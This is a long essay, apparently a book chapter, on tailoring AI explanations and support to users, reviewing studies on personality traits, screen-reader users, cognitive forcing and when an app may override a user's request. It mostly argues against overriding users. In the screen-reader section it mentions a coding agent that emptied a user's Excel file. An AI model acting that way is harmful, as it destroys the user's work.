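Researchers who look for lasting differences between users often start with personality. Many measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, because explanations take effort to read. Others measure the "Big Five" traits: openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards unpleasant emotions).

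Such traits usually change slowly in adults, but a preference linked to a trait may change much faster. Someone who enjoys hard thinking all their life might still want a one-line answer when they are in a hurry. None of the trait experiments below followed people for weeks to see whether the same setting continued to suit them.

Sorting people into "high" and "low" groups also makes the measurement of a trait look more exact than it is. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, measured need for cognition with six questions and divided 288 people at the median score of 3.5. The standard deviation was 0.76, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the people were within a quarter of a point of the dividing line. Slightly different answers to one or two questions could have moved them to the other group.

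The median also depends on who takes part. Someone who scored 3.6 counted as "high" in this study but would count as "low" in a group of philosophers with a median of 4. Cau and Spano themselves criticize the method, although most research on the trait uses it.

### Why different averages are not enough

Even a stable, well-measured difference between users doesn't by itself justify giving them different settings. The invented scores below, out of 10, show how well two groups understand a subject after short or detailed explanations.

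| Example | Group | Short explanations | Detailed explanations | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different averages | Enjoy effortful thinking | 8 | 9 | detailed |
| | Avoid effortful thinking | 5 | 6 | detailed |
| Crossover | Enjoy effortful thinking | 6 | 8 | detailed |
| | Avoid effortful thinking | 8 | 7 | short |

In the first example, the groups are three points apart, but both do better with detailed explanations, so an assistant would gain nothing from knowing a user's group. In the second, each group does better with a different setting. Statisticians call this a *crossover interaction*, because the groups' lines cross on a graph. With groups of equal size, the average score is 7.5 if everyone gets detailed explanations and 8 if each group gets its better setting.

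The groups in the crossover example also have nearly the same overall averages, 7 and 7.5. A researcher who compared only those averages might wrongly conclude that tailoring is pointless.

A benefit that is larger for one group than for another doesn't usually justify tailoring either. If detail adds three points for one group and one point for the other, both should get it. But if the extra reading is as bad as losing two points, the first group still gains a point overall while the second loses one, so the second is better off without the detail. This crossover appears once the researcher subtracts the effort of reading from the benefit.

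The theory of learning styles shows the risk of skipping this test. It holds that "visual" learners should get pictures and "verbal" learners should get words. In *Learning Styles* (2008), Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues reviewed the evidence and agreed that people do have preferences about how they receive information. But to justify matching lessons to learners, an experiment would have to randomly assign both kinds of learner to both kinds of lesson, assess everyone the same way, and find that the best lesson for one kind of learner was not the best for the other. Very few experiments had used this design, and several of those contradicted the theory. The types were popular and people could readily say which one they were, but there was no good evidence that matching lessons to them improved learning.

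### Need for cognition and explanations

Among experiments on user traits, *To Explain or not to Explain* (Millecamp, Htun and colleagues, 2019) has the clearest crossover, meaning an effect that reverses between groups of users. It compared two versions of a program that recommended songs from Spotify. Users picked a favorite artist and adjusted sliders for six qualities, such as tempo and danceability. In one version, each song also had a "Why?" button that opened a chart comparing the song's qualities with the user's settings. Seventy-one people made a 15-song playlist with each version and rated their confidence in each playlist.

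People with a low need for cognition were more confident in their playlists when they got explanations than when they didn't. In the second-highest quarter for need for cognition, confidence was almost the same with and without explanations, and in the highest quarter, people were more confident without them. If need for cognition made no difference to the effect of explanations, an interaction at least this strong would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

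The participants' comments suggest a reason. Eight people in the lower half named the explanations as the most useful part of the program. Three people with a high need for cognition found them unnecessary, one because it was "pretty obvious" from the genres why the program had picked the songs. Another lost confidence, perhaps reasonably, saying that the explanations had revealed "an arbitrary algorithmic decision" behind songs he didn't want.

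The crossover is still limited evidence for tailoring. It appeared only for confidence, which Millecamp and colleagues measured with one question, and not for trust, satisfaction or the other ratings. The highest quarter contained only about 18 people, and the researchers did not separately test whether explanations lowered confidence in that group.

It is also unclear how much an assistant should explain to someone with a high score. In Guesmi and colleagues' study of research-interest profiles, people with a high need for cognition preferred the most detailed explanations. The difference may come from the subject, since people can often work out for themselves why they might like a song but can't easily work out how software inferred their interests from their publications. An assistant with only the score can't determine whether a user wants more detail or has already worked out the explanation.

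### Tailored hints in a tutoring system

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia changed its tutoring software to suit particular traits. The software teaches students an algorithm for *constraint satisfaction problems*, in which every value has to fit a set of rules, as in a sudoku. It gives hints, and students can open up to six pages that explain why a hint appeared and how the software chose it.

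*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' cognitive abilities* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) describes a 2021 study by the same group. In that study, students low in conscientiousness learned more with explanations of the hints than without them, while highly conscientious students learned less. This crossover in learning is better evidence for tailoring than a crossover in how students felt would be. Students with a low need for cognition also paid less attention to the explanations, so students low in both traits seemed likely to benefit from explanations they tended to ignore.

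For the new experiment, the researchers recruited 39 students who were low in both traits. Sixteen used the original software, where they had to click a button to see an explanation. The other 23 used a version that automatically opened the first page of the explanation beside each hint. If they tried to close the explanations within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. Three of these students never received a hint, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

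| Result | Original version | Tailored version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read beyond the first page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average learning gain, as a share of the possible gain | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Opening the page automatically probably caused most of the difference, because seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it. Students also tended to find the explanations in the tailored version more distracting and confusing, but this could be chance in such small groups.

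The experiment shows that the new version was better for these students, but not that other students need a different one. All the participants were low in both traits, so the researchers couldn't test whether the effect reverses in students high in them. Perhaps all students would learn more if the first page opened by itself. The 2021 result is a reason to doubt that, but that study compared having explanations with not having them, rather than two ways of opening them. The learning effect is also far larger than is usual in educational experiments, especially for such a small change to the software, so the experiment needs repeating with more students.

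Systems can tailor explanations to a user's goal without a personality test. Bahel and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Hostetter and colleagues with a probability tutoring system that suggested whether students should solve an exercise alone, with help or not at all. The system told students who wanted to learn that a suggestion would help them learn, and told students who wanted to finish that it would save time. These explanations improved learning. A student can state such a goal in a few words and say when it changes.

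### Five problem-solving styles

Designers can also use types of user to improve a single version for everyone. The GenderMag method (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) describes five ways people differ in how they solve problems with technology. Two invented users, Abi and Tim, represent the opposite ends of each.

| Style | Abi | Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards risk | Avoids risks, including wasted time | Tolerates risks |
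| Confidence with computers | Lower than that of peers | Higher than that of peers |
| Motivation | Wants to get a task done | Enjoys technology for its own sake |
| Information processing | Gathers information comprehensively | Selects what to follow up |
| Learning | Follows a process | Tinkers |

Real people can have any combination of these styles. The "learning" style describes how someone explores new technology and is unrelated to the theory of visual and verbal learners.

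*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) used the five styles to reanalyze 16 experiments with 1,016 people. Each experiment tested one guideline for designing AI products, such as making clear why the system did what it did. Participants read descriptions of two imaginary products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. They then rated ten statements about each product from 1 to 7, including statements about trusting it and feeling in control. For each style, the researchers split each experiment's participants at the median and compared the two halves.

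In 95 of the 112 gaps found between the halves, the people nearer Abi's end gave the lower ratings. When a product gave no reasons for its actions, 61 percent of the people who didn't feel in control were risk-averse, while 67 percent of those who felt in control were risk-tolerant. Adding a button that offered an explanation made both groups feel more in control.

That result is a reason to give everybody the button. The researchers sorted the 112 gaps into three patterns: following a guideline closed the gap, helped both groups but one more than the other, or left the gap in place. In none of these patterns did a guideline help one group and hurt the other. The study is good evidence that cautious users have a worse time with many products, but weak evidence that they need different ones.

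Some of the gaps are probably due to chance. Sixteen experiments, ten statements, five styles and two products give 1,600 possible comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 80 would look significant even if the styles made no difference. But chance gaps should favor each end about equally often, so the lopsided result suggests many are real. The participants were also judging short descriptions of products they had never used.

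*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a field study in which three development teams applied the method to their own AI products. One team was explaining the moves of a board-game AI, another was predicting when frost would threaten grapes, and the third was developing advice on irrigation. The teams went through their products step by step, asking whether Abi would know what to do and why.

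The teams found 83 problems and fixed 47. The most common kind, with 27 cases, was output that Abi would struggle to interpret. In another 19, she would see no reason to look at the AI's information. The game team added a legend to a chart. The irrigation team replaced an unexplained rectangle on a graph with a picture of a tap at the time when the field would need water.

The teams' judgments about an imaginary user could be wrong. The method also had a major gap at first, because none of the teams considered that Abi might not believe the AI until they added a separate question about it. A member of the frost team then realized that the product gave farmers no way to act on their doubts, and said, "The assumption is that you believe me." To save time, the teams looked only at Abi's end of each style, so they may have missed problems that affect people like Tim.

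The fixes still seem to have helped people at both ends. In a separate test, Hamid and colleagues had 69 people without formal AI training use either the original or the fixed version of the board game. Those who used the fixed version understood the AI's reasoning better, whether their styles were closer to Abi's or to Tim's, but were no better at predicting its next move. The team had used a type of user to find a better default, and players didn't have to take a test first.

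### Experiments where traits predict little

Other researchers doubt that traits matter enough to justify the effort. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, had 149 people check comments that an AI had labeled as toxic or non-toxic. The software highlighted the ten words that had most influenced each label and showed each word's weight. After up to 20 minutes, participants rated their trust in the system and their understanding of it, then took a test of that understanding. The researchers also recorded how much participants interacted with the explanations.

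The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience with AI or any of the Big Five traits predicted these four results. Only age and openness predicted actual understanding, and age and the personality traits together explained about 11 percent of the variation in it. Participants who were 20 years older scored about one point lower, on average, on the 15-point test. More open people also scored slightly lower, which is hard to explain. No other characteristic reliably predicted any result, although there were weak signs in models that explained almost none of the variation.

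Nimmo and colleagues suggest that ordinary users may be much more similar than different, and question whether it is worth tailoring explanations to fine-grained characteristics. Their results do show that a designer can predict little from personality about how someone will get on with one particular explanation. But everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the study couldn't show whether some people would have done better with another kind. In the invented crossover example, a researcher who tested only detailed explanations would find scores of 8 and 7, and couldn't know that the second group does better with short ones.

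The loan study by Cau and Spano has a similar limitation. Its 288 participants decided whether to accept each of eight loan applications. Some got no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction with one of four kinds of explanation, such as similar past applicants or changes that would have reversed the prediction. People with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the rest and did not find the decisions easier. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important, followed by the explanation, then the AI's prediction and confidence.

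These tests compared only the two groups' overall results, so each group may still do best with a different explanation. Still, the trait looks less useful here than it did in the music study. Cau and Spano list other studies in which need for cognition didn't reliably predict results, on tasks such as identifying a painting's period and recommending exercises. They suggest the trait may matter less when a task is complex.

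In the loan study, the AI's reported confidence mattered more than people's need for cognition. When the AI reported high confidence in its prediction, people's odds of agreeing with it were more than three times as high, and they found the decision easier. The estimated effect of need for cognition on how difficult a decision felt was about a fifth as large as that of the AI's confidence, and too small to distinguish from zero.

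Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) found in *The Drawback of Insight* that users' traits changed the effect of explanations, but they did not find that tailoring explanations would help anyone. About 224 people saw 60 blurred pictures and rated how much they agreed with an AI's label for each. Some got no explanation, some got an empty one ("a trophy because it looks like a trophy"), and others got a meaningful one that mentioned a gold-colored cup and a square base. People who were high in neuroticism or uncomfortable with technology agreed more with the AI when it gave no explanation. Conscientiousness made no reliable difference.

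The paper recommends against giving anxious users explanations, but its analysis doesn't separate agreement with the 48 right labels from agreement with the 12 wrong ones. Explanations were useful if they made these users more willing to question a wrong label.

The advice to hide explanations from hesitant users also conflicts with the experiments on imaginary products, where an explanation button made risk-averse people feel more in control. A designer who followed those experiments would offer hesitant users more explanations. Both findings could be true, because someone who feels in control may find it easier to disagree.

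### Expertise and the task

Crossovers seem easier to find for expertise than for personality. Bahel and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues of a system that helps patients and their clinicians manage a speech impairment. Both groups saw a simpler explanation and a more detailed one, and each preferred the version the researchers had designed for it. Bahel and colleagues also describe a study by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations of an AI's suggestions in a decision game helped only the people who said they weren't good at the game, which fits the expertise reversal effect.

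Expertise is also easier for an assistant to notice than a personality trait. A user who asks why their router's 5 GHz channel keeps changing, for example, shows some knowledge of home networks. But expertise is less stable than a trait and applies only to one subject. A nurse may need definitions when she files her first tax return but not when she asks about medication. A permanent label of "beginner" or "expert" would therefore be wrong about most people some of the time.

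The study of toxic comments found no effect of experience with AI, but this is weak evidence about the effects of expertise. About 95 percent of participants rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale up to 10, so hardly any experts took part. Experience with AI is also different from knowledge of the subject the AI is explaining.

Differences between tasks can be as large as differences between people. The students who tried an unfamiliar agent wanted it to ask first much more when it was emailing a professor than when it was checking an assignment. An assistant could have predicted some of that difference from the task alone, but none of it from personality alone, which would give the same prediction for both tasks.

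### Guessing from gender or nationality

Assistants rarely know a user's personality but may know or guess their gender or country. Even when groups do differ on average, an assistant may learn almost nothing about a user from their group.

The reanalysis of the 16 experiments suggests that knowing a person's gender adds little to a guess about their styles. Of the 518 women, 262 (51 percent) were nearer Abi's end on at least three of the five styles, compared with 161 of the 469 men (34 percent), a difference far too large to be chance. But an assistant that treated every woman as Abi and every man as Tim would be right about most of a person's styles for 570 of the 987 people, and one that treated everyone as Tim would be right for 564. Using gender would improve the result by a net six people, and 256 women would get an assistant designed for someone less confident or more cautious than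 they are.

An assistant has to guess much better than that before tailoring is worthwhile. In the invented crossover example, let $q$ be the share of people in each group whom the assistant classifies correctly. With tailored explanations, the average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(8q + 6(1-q)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(8q + 7(1-q)\big) = 6.5 + 1.5q.$$

Giving everyone detailed explanations scores 7.5, so tailoring helps only when $q$ is above two thirds. An assistant that was right 58 percent of the time, about as often as the guess from gender, would score about 7.4. Its users would be slightly worse off than if it had given everyone detailed explanations, even though this example has a crossover.

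Preferences also differ by culture. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues surveyed people about their ideal AI. Chinese respondents considered it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. African American respondents resembled both groups in some ways. This is a good reason to test an assistant's defaults in more than one country, since a team in California could easily assume that everyone wants as much control as it does.

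Average differences between countries are a poor reason to give a user fewer approval prompts. If the average desire for control is half a standard deviation higher in one country than in another, researchers would usually call the difference medium-sized. But if both countries' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a random person from the first country wants more control than a random person from the second only 64 percent of the time. Guessing by country which of the two wants more control is therefore only somewhat better than a coin toss, which would be right 50 percent of the time, and asking them directly would usually be more accurate.

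Answering questions also takes time. The full GenderMag survey has 36 statements, and the need for cognition scale in the music study has 18. At five seconds per statement, the GenderMag survey takes three minutes. The answers indicate the user's general style, but not whether they want to see an email before the assistant sends it. Asking about the email directly takes a few seconds.

### Screen readers

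The case for tailoring is much stronger for some disabilities than for personality. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud and lets them work with the keyboard. An instruction such as "click the blue button on the right" is useless to them, however clearly an assistant explains it. Their need for keyboard instructions usually lasts for years, and they can state it in one sentence.

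For *From Struggle to Success*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built AskEase, an assistant for screen reader users. It gives numbered steps with one keyboard action each and avoids purely visual descriptions. Users can move through the steps with a shortcut, without leaving the program they need help with. Twelve blind people tried to complete two unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel with AskEase and two more with their usual tools, mostly search engines and chat assistants.

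Twelve screen reader users completed an average of 1.5 of two tasks within 20 minutes with AskEase, compared with 0.5 with their usual tools, and reported less effort and frustration. Their usual tools often gave long answers with instructions that required a mouse. Only two participants had told the tool that they used a screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions, so a saved setting might have helped the other ten without any new technology.

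The wording of the instructions can't explain the whole improvement, because AskEase also had access to the screen, the screen reader's latest output, and the software's documentation. A fairer test of tailoring would have given the usual assistants the same information. One participant, a programmer, did better without AskEase. He had a coding agent do both Excel tasks in under eight minutes, although it emptied the file and he had to recover from a copy.

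Even in this small group, people who shared a disability wanted different things from the assistant. Most liked short, direct answers, but one wanted to see every possible solution because it helped him learn. Another didn't know whether to press the keys in a shortcut together or one after the other, which a more experienced user would know. One participant cared most about speed, while another used a slower mode because it was more reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest separate beginner and advanced modes, and more flexible ways to move through an answer. An assistant that knows someone uses a screen reader can leave out mouse instructions, but it still has to find out whether they want one solution or several.

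## When what users prefer is not what helps them

An assistant can ask a screen reader user whether they want one solution or several, but the option they pick may not get the task done. What people ask for, what they choose, what they rate highly and what improves their results can all differ.

### Four measures that can disagree

Suppose Dev, a statistics student, tells his homework app to give him only the answers. Each answer comes with a link to the full working, and he usually opens it. He gives his highest ratings to sessions where the app led him through a problem with hints, because he felt he was learning. But in the exam he does best on the topics where the app made him try each problem before showing him anything.

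Dev says he wants only answers, but he chooses worked solutions. He rates hints highest, and he does best on exams when he tries the problems first. A developer who looked at only one of these measures would build a different app depending on which one it was.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites similar findings from education research, in which students preferred easy, passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but actually learned more from demanding, active teaching.

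Whether a result is better also depends on the user's goal. If Dev's homework is due in ten minutes and he will never use statistics again, just the answers may be what helps him. An app can't determine his goal from his homework questions alone.

### Mispredicting one's own choices

People may not know what drives their own choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 people who regularly handle email at work. Each participant saw 15 pairs drawn from a set of 16 imaginary emails, and picked the one in each pair they would rather have an AI help them answer. The set covered every combination of four factors: whether the email was urgent, whether it took much effort to answer, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, participants ranked the factors by importance.

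They ranked urgency first, at an average of 2.06, with effort close behind at 2.18. But urgency had almost no correlation with the emails they picked, while effort had a correlation of about 0.6.

The researchers then compared simple rules for predicting the 750 choices. A rule that weighted the factors by the participants' ranking was right 57.7 percent of the time, and one that weighted them equally was right 58.9 percent. A rule based on how strongly each factor was related to people's choices was right 61.3 percent.

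Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from behavior rather than from settings pages, but the evidence is fairly weak. The best rule beat the stated ranking by only about 27 choices out of 750, and its weights came from those same choices, which probably exaggerates its advantage. The researchers also used one ranking for everybody, so they didn't test whether an assistant would do badly by following each person's own ranking. Urgency could matter to many individuals and still have an average effect of zero, if half of them wanted help with urgent emails and the other half wanted to write those themselves.

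The choices were also hypothetical. Nobody saw a draft, so the study can't show which emails people would really hand over or whether the help would have improved their replies.

People who were uncomfortable with AI predicted their own choices worst. Their stated and revealed priorities had a correlation of −0.55, so they tended to have the order backwards. For people comfortable with AI, the correlation was 0.09, so their stated priorities barely predicted their choices either. How often people used AI made no significant difference. The uncomfortable group may have been very small, because its average rank for effort, 3.25, would fit a group of only four people.

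Lai and colleagues report that participants mentioned urgency in about 20 percent of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66 percent of their reflections afterwards. The researchers suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I wanted to avoid the effort". However, most of the increase probably occurred because the later answers covered nearly three times as many themes.

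### Preferred explanations and wrong turns

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports two driving-simulator studies that measured both participants' preferences and their performance. Participants directed a self-driving car through a small city with roadblocks. At each junction, an AI recommended a turn and explained why. About 30 percent of its recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants had learned to spot the faulty explanations that came with them. For example, an explanation that mentioned the weather always came with a wrong turn.

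In the first study, 30 people tried three kinds of explanation: a sentence, a picture with important areas highlighted, and a decision tree. They liked sentences best and decision trees least. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures. Decision trees took longest to read, but people using them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. Participants didn't reliably perform best with the kind they preferred, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest link.

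In the second study, with 60 people, software chose the kind of explanation at each junction. It kept two sets of probabilities for each driver. One set, $d_P$, favored the kinds of explanation the driver had said they would like to see again. The other, $d_T$, favored the kinds with which the driver had made fewer mistakes. The software combined them as

$$d_B = \lambda d_P + (1-\lambda)\, d_T.$$

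The weight $\lambda$ was a neural network's estimate of the probability that the driver would take the correct turn. If the network was 90 percent confident that they would, $\lambda$ was 0.9 and preferences counted much more than performance. If it was 80 percent confident that they would take a wrong turn, $\lambda$ was 0.2 and performance counted much more than preferences.

Suppose one driver's preferences give pictures a probability of 70 percent and sentences 20 percent, while their performance gives pictures 20 percent and sentences 60 percent. When $\lambda$ is 0.9, the software shows a picture 65 percent of the time and a sentence 24 percent. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, it shows a picture 30 percent of the time and a sentence 52 percent.

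Each participant used this balanced version and one of four alternatives. The version that followed only preferences got more positive feedback at the junctions than the balanced version, but participants using it accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes. At the end, participants also seemed to think the preference-only version had suited their preferences less well than the balanced one, though this difference could be due to chance. A developer who relied on a thumbs-up after each explanation would have picked the version that led to more mistakes.

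However, the balanced version did no better than software that considered only performance, or than giving everyone sentences. The study is therefore evidence against following preferences alone, but it doesn't show that developers need a formula for balancing preferences against performance. With about 15 people per comparison, it could have missed real differences. The software also had the correct turn for every junction, and outside an experiment, an assistant with that information should just recommend the correct turn.

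### Making people think first

Some systems are designed to make users do work they would rather skip. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts users who would otherwise accept advice quickly, so that they have to think. Doctors and pilots use checklists for the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for three quarters of the meals. In the ordinary versions, its advice and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, people saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

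| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced overreliance but didn't improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when its advice was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they got the advice immediately and about 67 percent of the time with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced people's reliance on correct advice.

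Forcing therefore becomes less attractive as the AI improves. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong only 10 percent of the time, forcing would raise accuracy by 19 points on a tenth of the meals and lower it by about 5 points on the rest, an overall loss of 2 to 3 points. Forcing could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did much more harm than ignoring good advice.

The researchers conclude that when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the versions they liked least. This overstates the conflict, because the average ratings of the ordinary and forcing versions were close enough for the difference to be due to chance. The conclusion is based on a correlation between higher ratings and worse performance on the meals where the AI was wrong. Forcing may have annoyed people while helping them, but people who noticed the AI's mistakes also had a good reason to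 like the AI less.

Only people with a high need for cognition rated forcing significantly lower (3.44 versus 3.75). The researchers also found that these people gained most from it. When the AI was wrong, their success at the whole task, including the replacement, rose from 2 to 11 percent, compared with 3 to 6 percent for everyone else. But the two groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent respectively. The evidence that forcing favors people who enjoy thinking is therefore mixed.

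It would not be surprising if people generally disliked forcing. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to Communications of the ACM.

### Later tests of forcing

Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

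In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

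Participants who examined assumptions overrelied on the AI least, but the difference was statistically reliable only when they were compared with the "what if" group, not with the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the control group to judge the AI's work correctly. Participants considered the two exercises together the most helpful, although that combination didn't have the lowest overreliance. The study didn't establish that any of the exercises was better than none.

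In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers, one participant copied the AI's output word for word when nothing slowed them down, but rejected the versions that added friction. The people who most need an interruption may be the least willing to accept it. The paper recommends that designers make any friction "a nudge, not a trap" and explain its purpose.

Designers could also make the AI's answers easier to check instead of harder to accept. Users who dislike being slowed down have little reason to object to easier checking. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

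### Varying the support by user

An assistant might apply forcing selectively if it helps some users and burdens others. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained software to help participants pick suitable exercises for fictional people. The software could choose among full advice, an explanation without advice, advice on request, and no help. It learned from 142 earlier participants which kind of help worked best, given a participant's need for cognition and the AI's confidence.

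In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people made more accurate decisions with this software than when they always saw full advice. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone. Neither experiment gave people the version designed for the other group, so the results don't show how much need for cognition contributed to the improvement.

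Buçinca and colleagues also trained a version to help people learn. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy version, but this advantage disappeared in the larger experiment. Within this group, those who learned more in the first experiment also enjoyed the task more. Dev might therefore like a demanding app better than his request for answers suggests.

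A personality questionnaire may be a poor way to decide which users need to be made to think before accepting an AI's advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people who overrelied on an AI kept doing so throughout a session, but their overreliance was only weakly related to need for cognition. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) instead adapted an assistant to each user's current trust, in studies with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Trust at the start of an interaction strongly predicted whether people relied on the AI, and well-timed pauses reduced overreliance.

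In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) showed participants deliberately wrong advice on easy logic puzzles and recorded who followed it. Two such tests were enough to sort people into "overreliers" and the rest with 92 percent accuracy.

The researchers then gave 526 people different kinds of support. The tailored version showed overreliers advice only when the AI was confident. Overreliers who used it scored 3 points above the AI's accuracy, while those who always saw advice first scored 3 points below it. But across all participants, tailoring the support and always showing advice first worked equally well. The simulated AI was uncertain exactly when it was wrong, so the software could remove all the wrong advice. A real assistant's confidence is a much less reliable sign of whether it is right.

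The other participants did about equally well with every version, but they took 51 seconds per puzzle with the one designed for them and 40 seconds with the one designed for overreliers. They also found the overreliers' version significantly more helpful. Here, users' opinions were a better guide to what would help them than the researchers' prediction.

### The argument for overriding a preference

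Suppose Dev's app refuses to show any answer until he has tried the problem. Its developer could defend this with three premises:

1. The app knows Dev's goal.
2. The app knows better than Dev what serves that goal.
3. Dev would agree to the change if he thought about it with the facts in front of him.

The developer concludes that the app may override his request.

The app could easily be wrong about the student's goal. It might classify him as studying for an exam when he is checking finished homework. His behavior won't necessarily show which he is doing, because he may open the worked solutions to learn the method or just to copy the steps his teacher wants to see.

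The second premise needs evidence about Dev in particular. Active teaching may work better for most students and still be wrong for someone who lacks the basics and makes no progress alone. Swaroop and colleagues designed support for careful users that slowed those users down, even though they had data from earlier users, a controlled task and the right answers.

The hardest premise to test is that Dev would agree on reflection, since a developer can always claim that a user would agree eventually. Agreement in advance is much better evidence. If Dev turned on a study mode in September, an app that withholds an answer in November is following his instruction. He should still be able to turn the mode off, because the app can't detect whether he is giving in to temptation or has run out of time.

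If each of the three premises independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51 percent. Dev can also correct the app more easily when its mistake is following his request. If it gives him an answer he shouldn't have looked at, he can change his request next time, but he has no obvious way to correct an app that ignores his requests.

The autonomy objection applies even if all three premises are true. Knowing what is good for someone doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for them, and how Dev does his homework is largely his own business. A defender of the app could reply that it needs some default, and that a default chosen for high ratings also steers him. That is a good reason to choose defaults by how well they help, but it does little to justify ignoring an explicit request.

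Methods for finding out what helps a user can raise the same objection. Swaroop and colleagues' tests depended on deliberately giving people wrong advice. This was harmless in puzzles about sick aliens, but an assistant that did it with real medical questions would deceive its users and could hurt someone.

The argument changes when users' preferences could harm other people. A hospital might require doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see an AI's. Because the rule would be for the patients' benefit, the hospital wouldn't need to show that the doctors really want the extra step.

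### Ways to respond without overriding

An assistant can also do something about a harmful preference while leaving the decision to the user.

| Response | What Dev's app does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the preference | Gives the answer | Dev may discover the cost only in the exam |
| Follow it and state the cost | Gives the answer and mentions that trying first usually improves exam results | He may ignore the note |
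| Ask | Asks whether he is studying for an exam or just needs to finish | It interrupts him, and he may answer carelessly |
| Offer a trial | Has him try first on one topic, then compares his scores a week later | It takes time, and the comparison may be unreliable |

None of the experiments above compared these four responses, so the choice depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and how often the situation will recur. Following the preference is reasonable when little is at stake. If Dev wants a bare answer to a trivia question, a note about learning would just be irritating.

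Telling a student the downside of his preference leaves the choice to him, and it takes little time if the app does it once. A five-second note on each of 200 homework questions would take about 17 minutes, and he would probably stop reading it, as people stop reading approval prompts.

Asking Dev works best when the question is about something he knows, such as whether he has an exam on Friday. He may be much worse at judging which kind of help teaches him most, like the students who preferred passive teaching.

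Only a trial gives him evidence about himself, and it has to measure what helps him. If the app asked him to rate each session at the end, he would again rate hints higher. Even quiz scores can mislead, because eight out of ten on one topic and six on another may only mean that the second topic was harder. A trial is therefore more useful for a habit that will last all year than for tonight's homework.

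### What developers tell their models to do

Under the published rules of two major developers, a model should in most cases follow the user's preference and state the drawbacks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but respect the user's final decision. A business that builds a product on the model can set stricter limits. In one of the document's examples, a business has set up a math tutor that gives hints, and the model should keep giving hints even when a student demands the full solution.

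Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives weight to users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and also warns against paternalism. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude considers worse, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it the user's way. The constitution's test for dependence on AI is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which is much like the third premise. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve.

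If Dev asked either company's general assistant for only the answers and said nothing else, these rules would favor giving them to him, perhaps with a short note. If he had mentioned wanting to get better at statistics, Claude would have a stronger reason to suggest trying the problems first. He would still make the final choice, unless he was using a tutoring product whose developer had restricted it to hints.

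## Settings that users adjust themselves

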